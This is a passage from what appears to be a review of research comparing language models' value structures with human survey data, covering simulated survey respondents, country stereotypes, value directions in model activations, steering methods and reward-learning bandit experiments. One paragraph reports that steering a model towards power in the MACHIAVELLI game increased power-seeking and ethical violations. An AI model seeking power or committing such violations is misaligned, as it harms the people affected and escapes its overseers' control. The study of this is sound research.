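OLMo had a mean absolute error of only 0.403, but its averages were unrelated to the human pattern. Gemma 2 matched the pattern best but had a much larger error than Phi-4. Someone choosing by error alone would prefer OLMo to Gemma 2, even though OLMo's averages don't show which groups support what.

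OLMo's result also shows how weak a test the error is. If *b* is the difference between the overall averages, *s*ₘ and *s*ₕ are the standard deviations of the model's and people's averages across the cells, and *r* is their correlation, then

RMSE² = *b*² + *s*ₘ² + *s*ₕ² − 2*r* *s*ₘ*s*ₕ.

For OLMo the last term is practically zero, so *s*ₕ can't be larger than OLMo's error of 0.502. A program that gave all 27 cells the overall human average would have an error of exactly *s*ₕ, and six of the eight models had larger errors.

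A high correlation can mislead too, because the cells mix different items with different groups. In the human data, moving the project closer reduced support by 0.285 points more among owners than among renters. For Gemma 2, the difference was only 0.027. Its support fell by nearly a full point across groups, about twice the human drop, and a strong response to distance can raise the correlation even if the model doesn't reproduce the difference between owners and renters.

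Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human owner–renter difference, but only because its errors cancelled.

| Extra loss of support among owners | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.194 | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.285 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.181 | 0.044 | 0.500 | 0.242 |

Qwen nearly erased the owner–renter difference among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents, so a planner who relied on the average would wrongly think that Qwen simulated homeowners well. Asking about the nearer project first also changed Qwen's owner–renter difference by 0.367, more than the difference itself. Phi-4 has the best combination of error and correlation in the table, but in at least half of the cells all its simulated respondents gave the same answer.

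Powdthavee (2026), *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, reports the opposite combination, in which models get the pattern roughly right but the spread badly wrong. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, received profiles of 93,901 WVS respondents and predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. Among people with similar incomes, satisfaction had an average standard deviation of 2.17. The models' predictions varied 24% to 60% less.

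The models reproduced the income pattern in average life satisfaction, which was higher by 0.22 points among people and 0.24 to 0.28 points in the models for each step up the survey's ten-step income scale. Powdthavee was more interested in the spread, because poorer people differ more from one another in life satisfaction than richer people do. To compare this pattern across sources with different overall spreads, he divided the standard deviation in each income group by the source's own average.

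In people, the relative spread falls by about 4.9 percentage points per income step. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reproduced this decline almost exactly. The other four models also showed a decline but made it too steep, by 29% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 78% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Powdthavee then estimated this decline separately in each country. Across 65 countries and territories, the rank correlation between the human and simulated declines ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. These correlations concern how income relates to the *spread* of life satisfaction, not how well the models ranked countries by average satisfaction. The analysis was exploratory and left out Iraq, where many respondents gave nearly identical numbers for income and satisfaction. Including Iraq hardly changes the rank correlations but greatly reduces the ordinary ones.

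Much of the pattern probably came from the respondents' profiles, which contained real answers to dozens of questions about hardship, trust, work and control over one's life. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles of 2,000 people, the decline in Claude's predictions barely changed. Ordinary regressions trained on the survey also compressed the spread and kept much of its pattern. The study is good evidence that models can turn detailed profiles into sensible predictions, but it doesn't show that they could predict the differences between income groups without real people's answers.

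### Country averages without the individuals

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) measured countries and individuals in the same simulation. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey in the role of 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. The results for Qwen depend heavily on which quantities are correlated.

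| Human and simulated answers compared across | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 1,260 combinations of country and question | 0.82 |
| The 42 question averages of one country | 0.69 (Bulgaria) to 0.91 (Finland) |
| The 30 country averages on one question | 0.44 (median) |
| The respondents in one country on one question | 0.03 (median) |

The first two figures are high partly because the questions use different scales. Averages on a scale from 0 to 10 are mostly higher than averages on a scale from 1 to 4, so a model scores higher by using each scale as intended. Only the third figure shows whether the model puts countries in the right order on a question. The fourth shows that the model predicts almost none of the differences between people within a country, while an ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21.

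Wang also ranked the countries by how well the model recovered each country's profile of 42 averages, and again by how well it recovered individuals. Of the 435 pairs of countries, 232 changed order between the rankings. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 218 pairs, so the model's success with a country's averages did not predict its success with individuals there. Switzerland had a profile correlation of 0.91 and an individual correlation of 0.014, while Israel had 0.75 and 0.077. The mismatch between the rankings is an extreme case of the general rule that relations between country averages need not hold within countries.

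Larger models given more detailed profiles may do better. In the Eurobarometer study by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, predicted individual Europeans' attitudes towards AI with correlations of 0.29 to 0.40. Statistical models trained on the survey reached 0.46 to 0.54. But these correlations were calculated across respondents from 27 countries, so some of the agreement may come from differences between countries.

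### Knowledge or stereotype?

A model could put countries in the right order by reproducing what others say about them, without having learned how their people answer surveys. Wang cites research on 49 cultures, published in 2005, which found that people agree about a nation's character even though their shared picture doesn't match its inhabitants' average personality. But a stereotype can also happen to be accurate, so the right order on one question doesn't show whether the model has learned the stereotype or the survey answers. Wang concedes that no experiment in Wang's study can separate these explanations, though they make different predictions about what else the model should get right.

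If a model knows a population, facts about a respondent should improve its answers. Wang tested this by adding facts to the profiles in stages. With only age, gender and year of birth, the median correlation across countries was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, the same as the name alone produced. Adding political views or education, work and income lowered the correlation slightly. Wang concludes that the name triggers a fixed assumption about the country, because a model that used each fact sensibly wouldn't become less accurate when given more.

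That inference is reasonable for these two models but not conclusive. The losses from extra facts were only about one and a half times the normal variation between identical runs, and a small model may handle a long description badly. False country names gave a mixed result. On questions whose scales run in the expected direction, the correlation with the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the true name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one, so the model does respond to the particular name. But the simulated answers didn't match the falsely named country well either, which is odd if the name triggers a complete ready-made picture.

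Knowledge should produce the right distances between countries as well as the right order. In Wang's study, Qwen's country averages had only 22% to 28% of the human spread, and its answers were too high on average for all 30 countries. The much larger models that Daryani and colleagues tested kept between 65% and roughly all of the spread. This larger spread is the best evidence that some models have learned more than national reputations, though they could have memorised published survey results.

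As a baseline, Wang predicted each country's average on a question from its neighbours in the same region, without a language model. This gave a median correlation of 0.55, against the model's 0.44, and less than a third of the model's error. A model could therefore rank countries correctly from regional similarities alone, such as those among Nordic countries. To show knowledge of a particular country, it would have to predict how that country differs from its neighbours.

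A model can have roughly the right associations and still rank countries in the wrong order. Qwen ranked them backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, including whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation was −0.82. Ten of the 11 had scales that run against the direction of the question, and the prompt gave only numbers. When Wang named the ends of the scale in words, the model no longer did worse on such questions. It had misread the scale, an error that unsigned distances between countries would not have revealed.

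Wang suggests that the models do best on what people say publicly about a country, such as whether its citizens trust the police, and worst on private matters such as health, income and safety after dark. This would fit the stereotype explanation. But the private questions that came out backwards also had reversed scales, so the contrast is weak evidence until someone repeats the test with the scales labelled.

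Change over time is a different test, since a stereotype can stay the same while a country changes. Daryani and colleagues asked the four models about each country in the years of its past surveys, from about 1999 to 2023. On average, the models' answers for a country shifted in roughly the right direction. But nearly every country had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by shifting its answers that way for all of them.

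The researchers therefore compared each model's steps with the real ones, then shuffled the model's steps across periods and compared again. If a model reproduces the timing of a country's changes, shuffling should reduce the match.

| | Share of real change reproduced | Loss of match after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 0.049 (not significant) |
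| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68% | 0.003 (not significant) |

The first column covers the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, and the loss is on the scale of a correlation. Qwen moved countries furthest, but the timing of its shifts bore no relation to when the countries had actually moved. Six countries, including India, Japan and Jordan, had reversed direction. The model turned back at the right time and covered at least half of the real distance in only four of the 24 combinations of these countries and the models. When the prompt named no year, the answers best matched a survey that was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

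Daryani and colleagues connect this to essentialism, the belief that a group has a fixed nature. The results fit that reading, though they would also fit a model with accurate but old information. Survey noise also matters, because half of the 40 countries had paths too uncertain to classify, and errors in the human steps would weaken the timing match even for a perfect model.

*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) tested six models that can read images. The researchers showed each model pictures of the same person in different religious, national and economic settings and asked what the person values. GPT-5.4 sorted the answers into moral themes, of which the researchers kept authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each pair of settings, they checked whether a theme featured more in the model's answers for the setting whose population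 scores higher on it in surveys. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Settings compared | Human reference | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 47% | 82% |
| Countries | WVS | 48% | 70% |
| Religions | WVS | 44% | 64% |
| Income levels | WVS | 52% | 74% |

No model did well throughout. Qwen3.6-27B, which did best on countries by the first questionnaire, agreed with the WVS on only 58% of pairs. All six models also made the same error, which averages over the three themes hide. In the WVS, people with lower incomes put more weight on authority, but the models attributed more respect for order and hierarchy to people in richer surroundings. The error became weaker on average when a written description replaced the picture, so it comes partly from language and partly from the images.

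Six models made the same mistake, which suggests that they share an association between wealth and authority. But Howard and colleagues note that agreement below chance doesn't prove stereotyping. The models describe somebody else, while survey respondents describe themselves. The survey items also measure confidence in the army, the police and strong leaders, which isn't quite the same as valuing hierarchy.

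The clearest sign of stereotyping comes from changing the person in the picture instead of the setting. Gemma 3 ordered income levels correctly 85% of the time when the pictures showed Black people and 19% of the time when they showed Middle Eastern people. Howard and colleagues suggest that Gemma 3 and three other models may attribute faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever their circumstances. However, the human reference is a worldwide average for each income level, which may not describe the Middle East.

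How a model arrives at a correct ranking of countries matters when the question is new, the country has changed, or the model has to say something about a particular person. It may not matter to someone who needs only a rough ranking on a familiar question. Howard and colleagues add that even a model that reproduced every survey ranking could be wrong to infer an individual's values from a photograph. Gemma 4 31B, which they examined separately, refused to make such inferences more than 90% of the time.

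## Measurements inside the model: value directions and country distances

Questionnaires and simulated surveys measure only what a model writes, but researchers can also measure its internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of up to several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. If the model has learned how human values relate to each other, related values should produce similar activations, even if its survey answers are noisy.

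### How to find a value in the activations

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, first posted in September 2025, locates each of Schwartz's ten values in four steps:

1. Put real users' questions to a model, once with no instruction about values and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value.
2. Have a second model sort the responses into those that express the value and those that don't.
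3. Average the activations at one layer over all the words of each response.
4. Subtract the average for the second group from the average for the first.

The result is a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction:

v = mean activation when the value is expressed − mean activation when it is not.

The questions came from a pool of 26,334, and averaging over many responses should cancel out their other content. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Schwartz's circle predicts a similarity for every pair of values. For example, tradition and conformity should have similar directions, while tradition and stimulation should have roughly opposite ones.

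A direction shows where a value affects the activations, but not how highly the model ranks that value. A model that always ranked tradition last could still have a clear direction for tradition, because it can recognise and write about tradition.

The direction also depends on what the value is contrasted with. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security. The texts with it were full of words like "digital" and "online", so a direction built from the two sets would partly represent computers. Of the 25 most frequent words in the security texts, 22 were not among the 25 most frequent in the other texts. That number fell to 8 when the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each text to express the opposite value in the same setting.

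Jin and colleagues also calculated the direction differently. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart and used the direction along which its output changes fastest. About 100 pairs of texts were enough to steer a model but may not be enough to measure angles. The activations of Llama 2 7B, their main model, have 4,096 coordinates, so many directions will separate 200 texts perfectly, and which one the classifier finds depends partly on how it is trained.

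### Flat is not the same as circular

For each value, *Dual Mechanisms* derives one direction from the responses without a value instruction (intrinsic) and one from the responses with it (prompted). It then splits each pair into a shared axis and a difference axis. If the two directions have equal lengths, the shared axis is their average and the difference axis points from one to the other.

In Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components explain 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. If the axes were spread evenly over the nine dimensions that ten centred points can fill, two components would explain only 22%. The shared axes therefore lie close to a plane, but this doesn't show that they form a circle on it or that the values are in the right order. Part of the 72.5% could also be an artefact, because the method that produces the axes doesn't determine their signs, and the paper's definition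 fixes only the sign of the difference axis. If a few shared axes pointed the wrong way, that alone would concentrate the variance.

Procrustes alignment with the theoretical circle is a better test. The scores below are again 1 minus the mismatch.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions: shared axes | 0.707 | 0.595 | 0.643 |
| Four regions: random directions | 0.558 | 0.532 | 0.532 |
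| Four regions: shuffled labels | 0.556 | 0.464 | 0.472 |
| Ten values: shared axes | 0.294 | 0.244 | 0.254 |
| Ten values: random directions | 0.231 | 0.239 | 0.247 |
| Ten values: shuffled labels | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

The researchers describe the fit for the four regions as strong, but two unrelated maps of four points would score about 0.5 (3/6) on average, because four points on a flat map have only six free coordinates. For the ten values, all three models beat shuffled labels, but only Qwen2.5-7B clearly beats random directions. Both baselines should score about 0.17, and it is unclear why random directions score higher than shuffled labels. The questionnaire answers of simulated people scored 0.71 to 0.88 for the same ten values, so the circle is much fainter in these activations than in what models write when a prompt names a value.

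The difference axes show no circle, possibly because subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one gives similar directions for every value, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 between values. The researchers suggest that this common part is a general tendency to comply with the system prompt. Pushing two models along it made them somewhat better at following an instruction about gender in translations, which is unrelated to Schwartz's values. An instruction to hold a value therefore seems to add something that is the same for any value, and whatever circle there is comes from what prompted and unprompted responses have in common.

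### Why opposite values can look alike

Jin and colleagues found that values from the same region of the circle tend to have similar directions in Llama 2. So do the five values that Schwartz associates with growth and self-expansion. But some opposing values also have similar directions, including security and self-direction. The researchers conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with ours.

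There is a less interesting explanation. All the directions may share a component that has nothing to do with any particular value, such as the difference between earnest and neutral prose. Suppose each direction is the sum of this common part and a part that follows the circle, at right angles to each other, and the common part has *k* times the squared length of the other. Two values separated by an angle θ on the circle then have a cosine similarity of

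(*k* + cos θ) / (*k* + 1).

If *k* is 2, the similarity is 0.94 between neighbouring values among the ten and 0.33 between exact opposites. Security and self-direction would then look alike even in a model that arranged all ten values perfectly. Jin and colleagues do not remove the common part by subtracting the average of the directions before comparing them. This does not undermine their grouping result, which depends on which pairs are more similar than others.

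Subtracting the average introduces some negative similarities, as it does with questionnaire ratings. With 20 values, the average similarity would be about −0.05 even if the values were unrelated. A few negative similarities are therefore evidence of conflict only if they occur between values expected to conflict.

### Two ways to steer, and only one finds the circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, September 2026) subtracts the average and tests all the pairs together. The study uses 20 values, the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity. For each value, it uses 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one that is neutral about it. It then correlates the 190 similarities between directions with those the circle predicts, cos(18° × steps apart).

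They compared seven ways of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Four start from the difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three search for a change that makes the model choose the value-expressing answer more often. In the table, "match" is the rank correlation with the circle, and "gain" is the percentage-point rise in how often the model chose the value-expressing answer.

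| | Qwen3.5-9B: match | Qwen3.5-9B: gain | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Llama 3.1 8B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From differences in activations* | | | | |
| Sparse features (SAS) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Mean difference (CAA) | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Curved path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| *From the effect on answers* | | | | |
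| Preference training (BiPO) | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Direct optimisation (OPT) | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| Simulated training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| *Activations without steering* | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

On Qwen, direct optimisation steers about as well as most of the other methods, but its directions have almost no relation to the circle. This can happen because many different changes to the activations can produce the same answer, and the search stops at any that works. Successful steering therefore does not prove that a direction is the model's own representation of a value. The comparison is less clear on Llama, because the three answer-based methods also steer much less effectively than the best of the others.

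The published p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, treat the 190 pairs as independent. Dependence between pairs usually widens the range of chance scores, but it has little effect here because every value on the circle has the same average similarity to the others. Scores from shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of at most √(1/170), or 0.077. But they can have a long upper tail, so the probability of getting a correlation of 0.5 by chance could be closer to one in several thousand than one in ten trillion. The better scores are still far above chance, unlike those of the answer-based methods.

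The circle was clearer in larger models. With mean differences, the match rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The circle was weaker in models trained to follow instructions, and the match for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.46 to 0.24 with this training. *Dual Mechanisms* mainly examined instruction-tuned models, which may be one reason its circle is so faint.

Small differences between models don't mean much, because the same model can get quite different results within the paper. Llama 3.1 8B has a match of 0.50 in the comparison of methods and 0.37 in the comparison of models, even though both use mean differences.

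Some of the circle may also come from the labels. Most of the examples are arguments that annotators marked with several values. The source's 9,324 arguments produced about 25,500 examples, so a typical argument counts towards two or three values. If arguments for tradition are often also arguments for conformity, the two directions will be similar simply because they come from overlapping material. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with about half the examples carrying a single value. The match for mean differences fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. They point out that the match for unsteered activations fell too, which suggests the change of examples caused part of the drop. The circle doesn't depend entirely on overlapping labels, but nobody has yet measured it without shared labels.

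### The circle in the wording

A circle in the activations, like one in questionnaire answers, may reflect only what value words mean. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* recovered much of the human value structure from the wording of Schwartz's questionnaire, without using any answers. At first, nearly all the similarities between the embeddings of the 57 portraits were positive. Subtracting the average embedding from each one removed what the portraits have in common as short sentences about what matters to someone, and clear negative correlations appeared. Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations from the embeddings then correlated at 0.74 with those from people in 49 countries, which accounts for 55% of the variation. After Procrustes alignment, the positions on the two axes of the map agreed with the human ones at 0.88 and 0.82.

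None of the steering directions came as close to the theoretical circle. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one study uses human correlations as its reference and the other uses an ideal circle, but they provide a benchmark. A researcher who finds a circle in a chatbot's activations should check whether it fits better than one built from embeddings of the same texts. Partial RSA could do this by controlling for the embedding distances.

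The questionnaire is public, so the embedding model may have seen it during training. The researchers consider this a minor issue because they never told the model what they were looking for. Their reason is not fully convincing, because texts about Schwartz's theory could have taught the model which portraits belong together, whether or not anyone told it the purpose.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested one version of the objection by paraphrasing every question and answer. The match for mean differences stayed at 0.46 on Qwen and 0.49 on Llama. *Dual Mechanisms* found that directions from English texts also changed answers to the questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Both results make it unlikely that the directions depend on particular words. But a paraphrase or a translation keeps the meaning, so neither result shows whether the directions represent the meaning of values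 or the priorities among them.

The meanings of value words and the structure of human values may not be fully separable. People probably write about tradition and obedience together partly because those who care about one tend to care about the other, so a model that learns what the words mean from such texts will also learn some of that structure. The objection therefore matters for claims about a model's own priorities, but not for claims that it understands how values relate.

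### Pushing on one value and watching the others

Steering can show whether the circular arrangement of values affects a model's choices. A researcher can steer the model towards tradition and then test it on all the other values. If the arrangement does affect its choices, the model should also move towards conformity and away from stimulation. If the similarity between two directions is only a by-product that later layers don't use, steering along one should have no consistent effect on the other.

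Part of this effect follows from the geometry. When two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, pushing along one also pushes 0.8 times as far along the other. The test is still informative, because the part that the two directions share might not have influenced the model's choices.

For all 380 ordered pairs of their 20 values, Abootorabi and colleagues measured how much steering the model towards one value changed how often it chose answers expressing the other. Some values are easier to steer towards and some are easier to raise, so they subtracted the average effect of steering towards the first value and the average effect on the second. They then grouped the pairs by distance on the circle, from one step to ten, and checked whether the effect declined with each step. A score of 1 means that it declined at every step.

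| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Four methods based on differences in activations | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Three methods based on the effect on answers | 0.08 to 0.20 | below 0 |

The higher scores are good evidence that the arrangement affects what the models choose. The lowest scores are less certain, because a rank correlation over ten distances has a standard error of about 0.33 when there is no real relation. The researchers also report that the match with the circle predicts these side effects better than the gain on the target value does. The difference is 0.06 on one measure and 0.18 on another, and 14 cases (seven methods on two models) are too few to establish either.

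Abootorabi and colleagues say that steering suppresses opposing values, but these scores can't show that because they are calculated after subtracting the average change. Suppose steering a model towards tradition makes it choose conformity 8 percentage points more often and stimulation 2 points more often, and the average rise is 5 points. After subtracting the average, conformity is at +3 and stimulation at −3, even though the model chose stimulation more often than before. A steering method that raised every value would get a perfect score if it raised neighbouring values most and opposing values least. To show suppression, researchers would need to report the changes before subtracting the average.

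Word meaning could also explain part of the transfer. In these tests the model chooses between an answer that expresses a value and one that doesn't, so steering that made it favour talk of rules and custom would raise its scores for both tradition and conformity. Results from choices between two competing values would be harder to explain this way. *Dual Mechanisms* uses such dilemmas, but reports only whether steering makes the model more likely to choose the intended value.

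The same study also steered Qwen2.5-7B while it took MACHIAVELLI, a test based on text adventure games. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. The opposition between the two values therefore appears in the model's actions in a game, not only in which sentences it prefers. However, this result covers only one pair of values, and that pair is among the easiest to tell apart.

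### Countries that are close together

The same approach works for populations. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three models 9,261 everyday situations based on the social norms of 75 countries, such as what a host should do with a wrapped gift. Each prompt named the country. They recorded the activations at the last word of the prompt, just before the model began to answer, and averaged them for each country. They then subtracted the average of all the countries from each country's average and calculated the distance between each pair of countries.

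The WVS covers 43 of these countries, which form 903 pairs. Arif and colleagues described each country by 35 numbers from the survey, calculated the distance between each pair of countries, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with WVS distances | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| After removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
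| Highest correlation at any layer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| After removing geography, same layer | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The researchers chose the layers in the top two rows in advance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the correlations, as none of 2,000 shuffles of the country labels gave one as high as the real labels did. Geography is a more plausible explanation. The distance in kilometres between two countries correlates with their WVS distance at 0.25, and whether they are in the same part of the world correlates with it at 0.28, which is as high as Gemma's correlation.

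But the distances between countries inside a model can match survey distances as well as geographic distances do without simply reproducing geography. When Arif and colleagues removed the effects of kilometres, world region and subregion from both the model and survey distances, most of the correlation remained. Among pairs of countries with similar geographic distance and location, those with similar survey answers therefore also tend to be closer inside the model. The pattern is clearest for Qwen. The partial correlations don't control for religion, language or wealth, any of which could make two countries similar in both the survey and the texts that models learn from.

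The agreement may also come from the situations themselves. Each country has its own set, about 120 on average, taken from a description of its customs. Two countries with many situations about elders and family duty would be close together even if their names had no effect on the model's activations. The researchers also recorded activations for the same situations without the country, and elsewhere in the paper they subtract these to isolate what the name adds. They don't report the correlation with the WVS after this subtraction, which would show whether the agreement comes from the situations or the names.

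The models' distances between countries match one another more closely than they match the survey's. Over all 2,775 pairs of the 75 countries, the correlations between models range from 0.70 to 0.86. Arif and colleagues think this shared arrangement reflects how the training texts describe countries. This is the word-meaning objection applied to countries, and it fits the possibility that models learn national reputations more than survey answers.

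### A structure the model does not use

Arif and colleagues also tested prompts containing a false claim about a country, for example that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. This helps distinguish whether a model has a structure from whether it acts on it.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice fits the real norm, country named | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
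| Advice fits the real norm, false claim added | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |
| Similarity of country distances before and after the false claim | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Llama's arrangement of countries was almost unchanged, yet its advice followed the real norm less than a third as often. A structural score based on its activations would have barely reflected this change in advice. Qwen's arrangement changed more, and Qwen also rejected the claim most often.

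Llama retained its knowledge of the real norm despite the false claim in the prompt. When the researchers stopped it from attending to the words of the claim while it answered, the share of advice that fitted the real norm rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in a sample of 400 situations, close to the 58.8% measured without any claim in the prompt.

Another internal distance did correlate with behaviour. In all three models, naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country, which suggests that their default setting is close to an American one. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across the 75 countries. But this is only a correlation. To test whether a more human-like arrangement improves a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the arrangement, for example by training the model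 on human judgements of similarity.

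## Experiments that change the structure: does a closer match improve behaviour?

Existing models differ in many ways besides structure, so comparing them can't show whether a more human-like structure improves behaviour. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) note that some computer vision models with more human-like representations are also harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. The representations may make the models harder to fool, or better training may produce both traits. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the structure and keeping everything else the same.

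If researchers train a model to match human distances, a closer match on those distances shows only that the training worked. To find out whether behaviour improved, they have to test something other than the training target, such as how the model responds to a disguised harmful request.

### Learning values from feedback

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) begins with a robot assistant that receives a small penalty for stealing candy. Ideally, the robot would then avoid other thefts without trying them first, but this depends on which actions it treats as similar to stealing candy.

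In their experiments, each agent has a fixed matrix of similarities between actions and learns only which scores go with them. Their theory assumes that the agent predicts the score of a new action by Gaussian process regression:

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

Here y lists the scores of the actions the agent has already tried, measured from the average. K contains the similarities among those actions, and K* contains the similarities between them and the new one. The prediction is a weighted sum of the old scores, with more weight on actions that resemble the new one. Multiplying by K⁻¹ reduces the weight of old actions that resemble each other, so near-duplicates don't count twice.

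With two old actions that are equally similar to the new one, the formula becomes

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d),

where c is the similarity between the new action and each old one, and d is the similarity between the two old ones. Suppose an agent has learned that refusing to pay a taxi scores −2 and stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper scores −1. It must now judge whether to pick up illegal items at the post office.

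| | c | d | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarities | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.20 |
| Agent with the wrong c | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| Agent with the wrong d | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.64 |

A mistake of 0.4 in c changes the prediction by 0.80, while the same mistake in d changes it by 0.44. The agent with the wrong c has little reason to avoid the new action. Wynn and colleagues extend this result to any number of old actions. The prediction error grows in proportion to mistakes about how new actions relate to old ones, and more slowly with mistakes about how old actions relate to each other.

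To connect these mistakes with a structural score, they treat the entries of the human and agent matrices as random numbers with mean zero and the same variance, σ². If corresponding entries have a correlation of ρ, the differences between them have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.41σ for uncorrelated matrices, 1.10σ at a correlation of 0.4 and 0.45σ at 0.9.

The derivation makes strong simplifications. It treats the entries as independent, although similarities that share an action are related. It also assumes that all the old actions are equally similar to one another and to the new one, and it allows only one kind of mistake at a time. Most importantly, "error" here means a departure from what an agent with human similarities would predict, and that prediction may differ from the score people give. The theory therefore assumes that human similarities are a good guide to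 human values, which only an experiment can show.

Feedback removes the reflection problem. The agent soon learns from the rewards which end of the scale people approve of, so a structure without a direction is enough here.

### The bandit experiments

The agents learned in a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner finds out how good each option is by trying it. In the first version, Wynn and colleagues gave 50 imaginary actions moral scores from −3 to 3 and computed a similarity matrix directly from those scores. They then added errors to the matrix by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones and recomputing the similarities.

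Only the matrix changes, so this is a true intervention. Over more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, the rank correlation between the matrix's alignment and the average reward was 0.65 to 0.75. The correlation between alignment and the number of immoral choices was −0.70 to −0.80. When the matrix was severely damaged, the agents did worse than a method that uses no similarities. But the undamaged matrix came from the same scores the agents had to learn, so it practically contained the answers.

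The second version used human judgements. The researchers rewrote 50 situations from the Justice part of ETHICS, a collection of moral examples, as actions such as asking a police officer for directions. They recruited 200 people to judge how similar the actions were, which gave more than 20 judgements for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100, with 20 people for each of ten qualities. Each run then had two phases:

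1. The agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with a random ten on offer each time. It drew a plausible score for each action from its current predictions and took the highest, so it sometimes tried actions it was unsure about.
2. After each choice it received the average human rating, plus a little noise, and updated its predictions.
3. In the second phase it chose among the other 25 actions without any further learning.

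The similarity matrices came from 20 language models. For 16 of them, the researchers calculated distances between embeddings. They asked the other four, all GPT models, how related each pair of actions was. Correlations with human similarity judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest. The GPT figures may be too low because those models rated how related the actions were, while people rated how similar they were. Stealing something and returning it, for example, are closely related but not similar.

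The table gives the rank correlation of a matrix's alignment with the average reward and with the number of choices that people rated below 50. If alignment helps, the reward columns should be positive and the others negative.

| Quality the agent learned | Reward, first phase | Choices below 50, first phase | Reward, new actions | Choices below 50, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
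| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For new actions, higher alignment was associated with better results on nine of the ten qualities. As the theory predicts, alignment on the similarities between old and new actions mattered most. Alignment on those pairs alone correlated at 0.77 with the moral reward on new actions, compared with 0.50 for alignment on the old actions alone.

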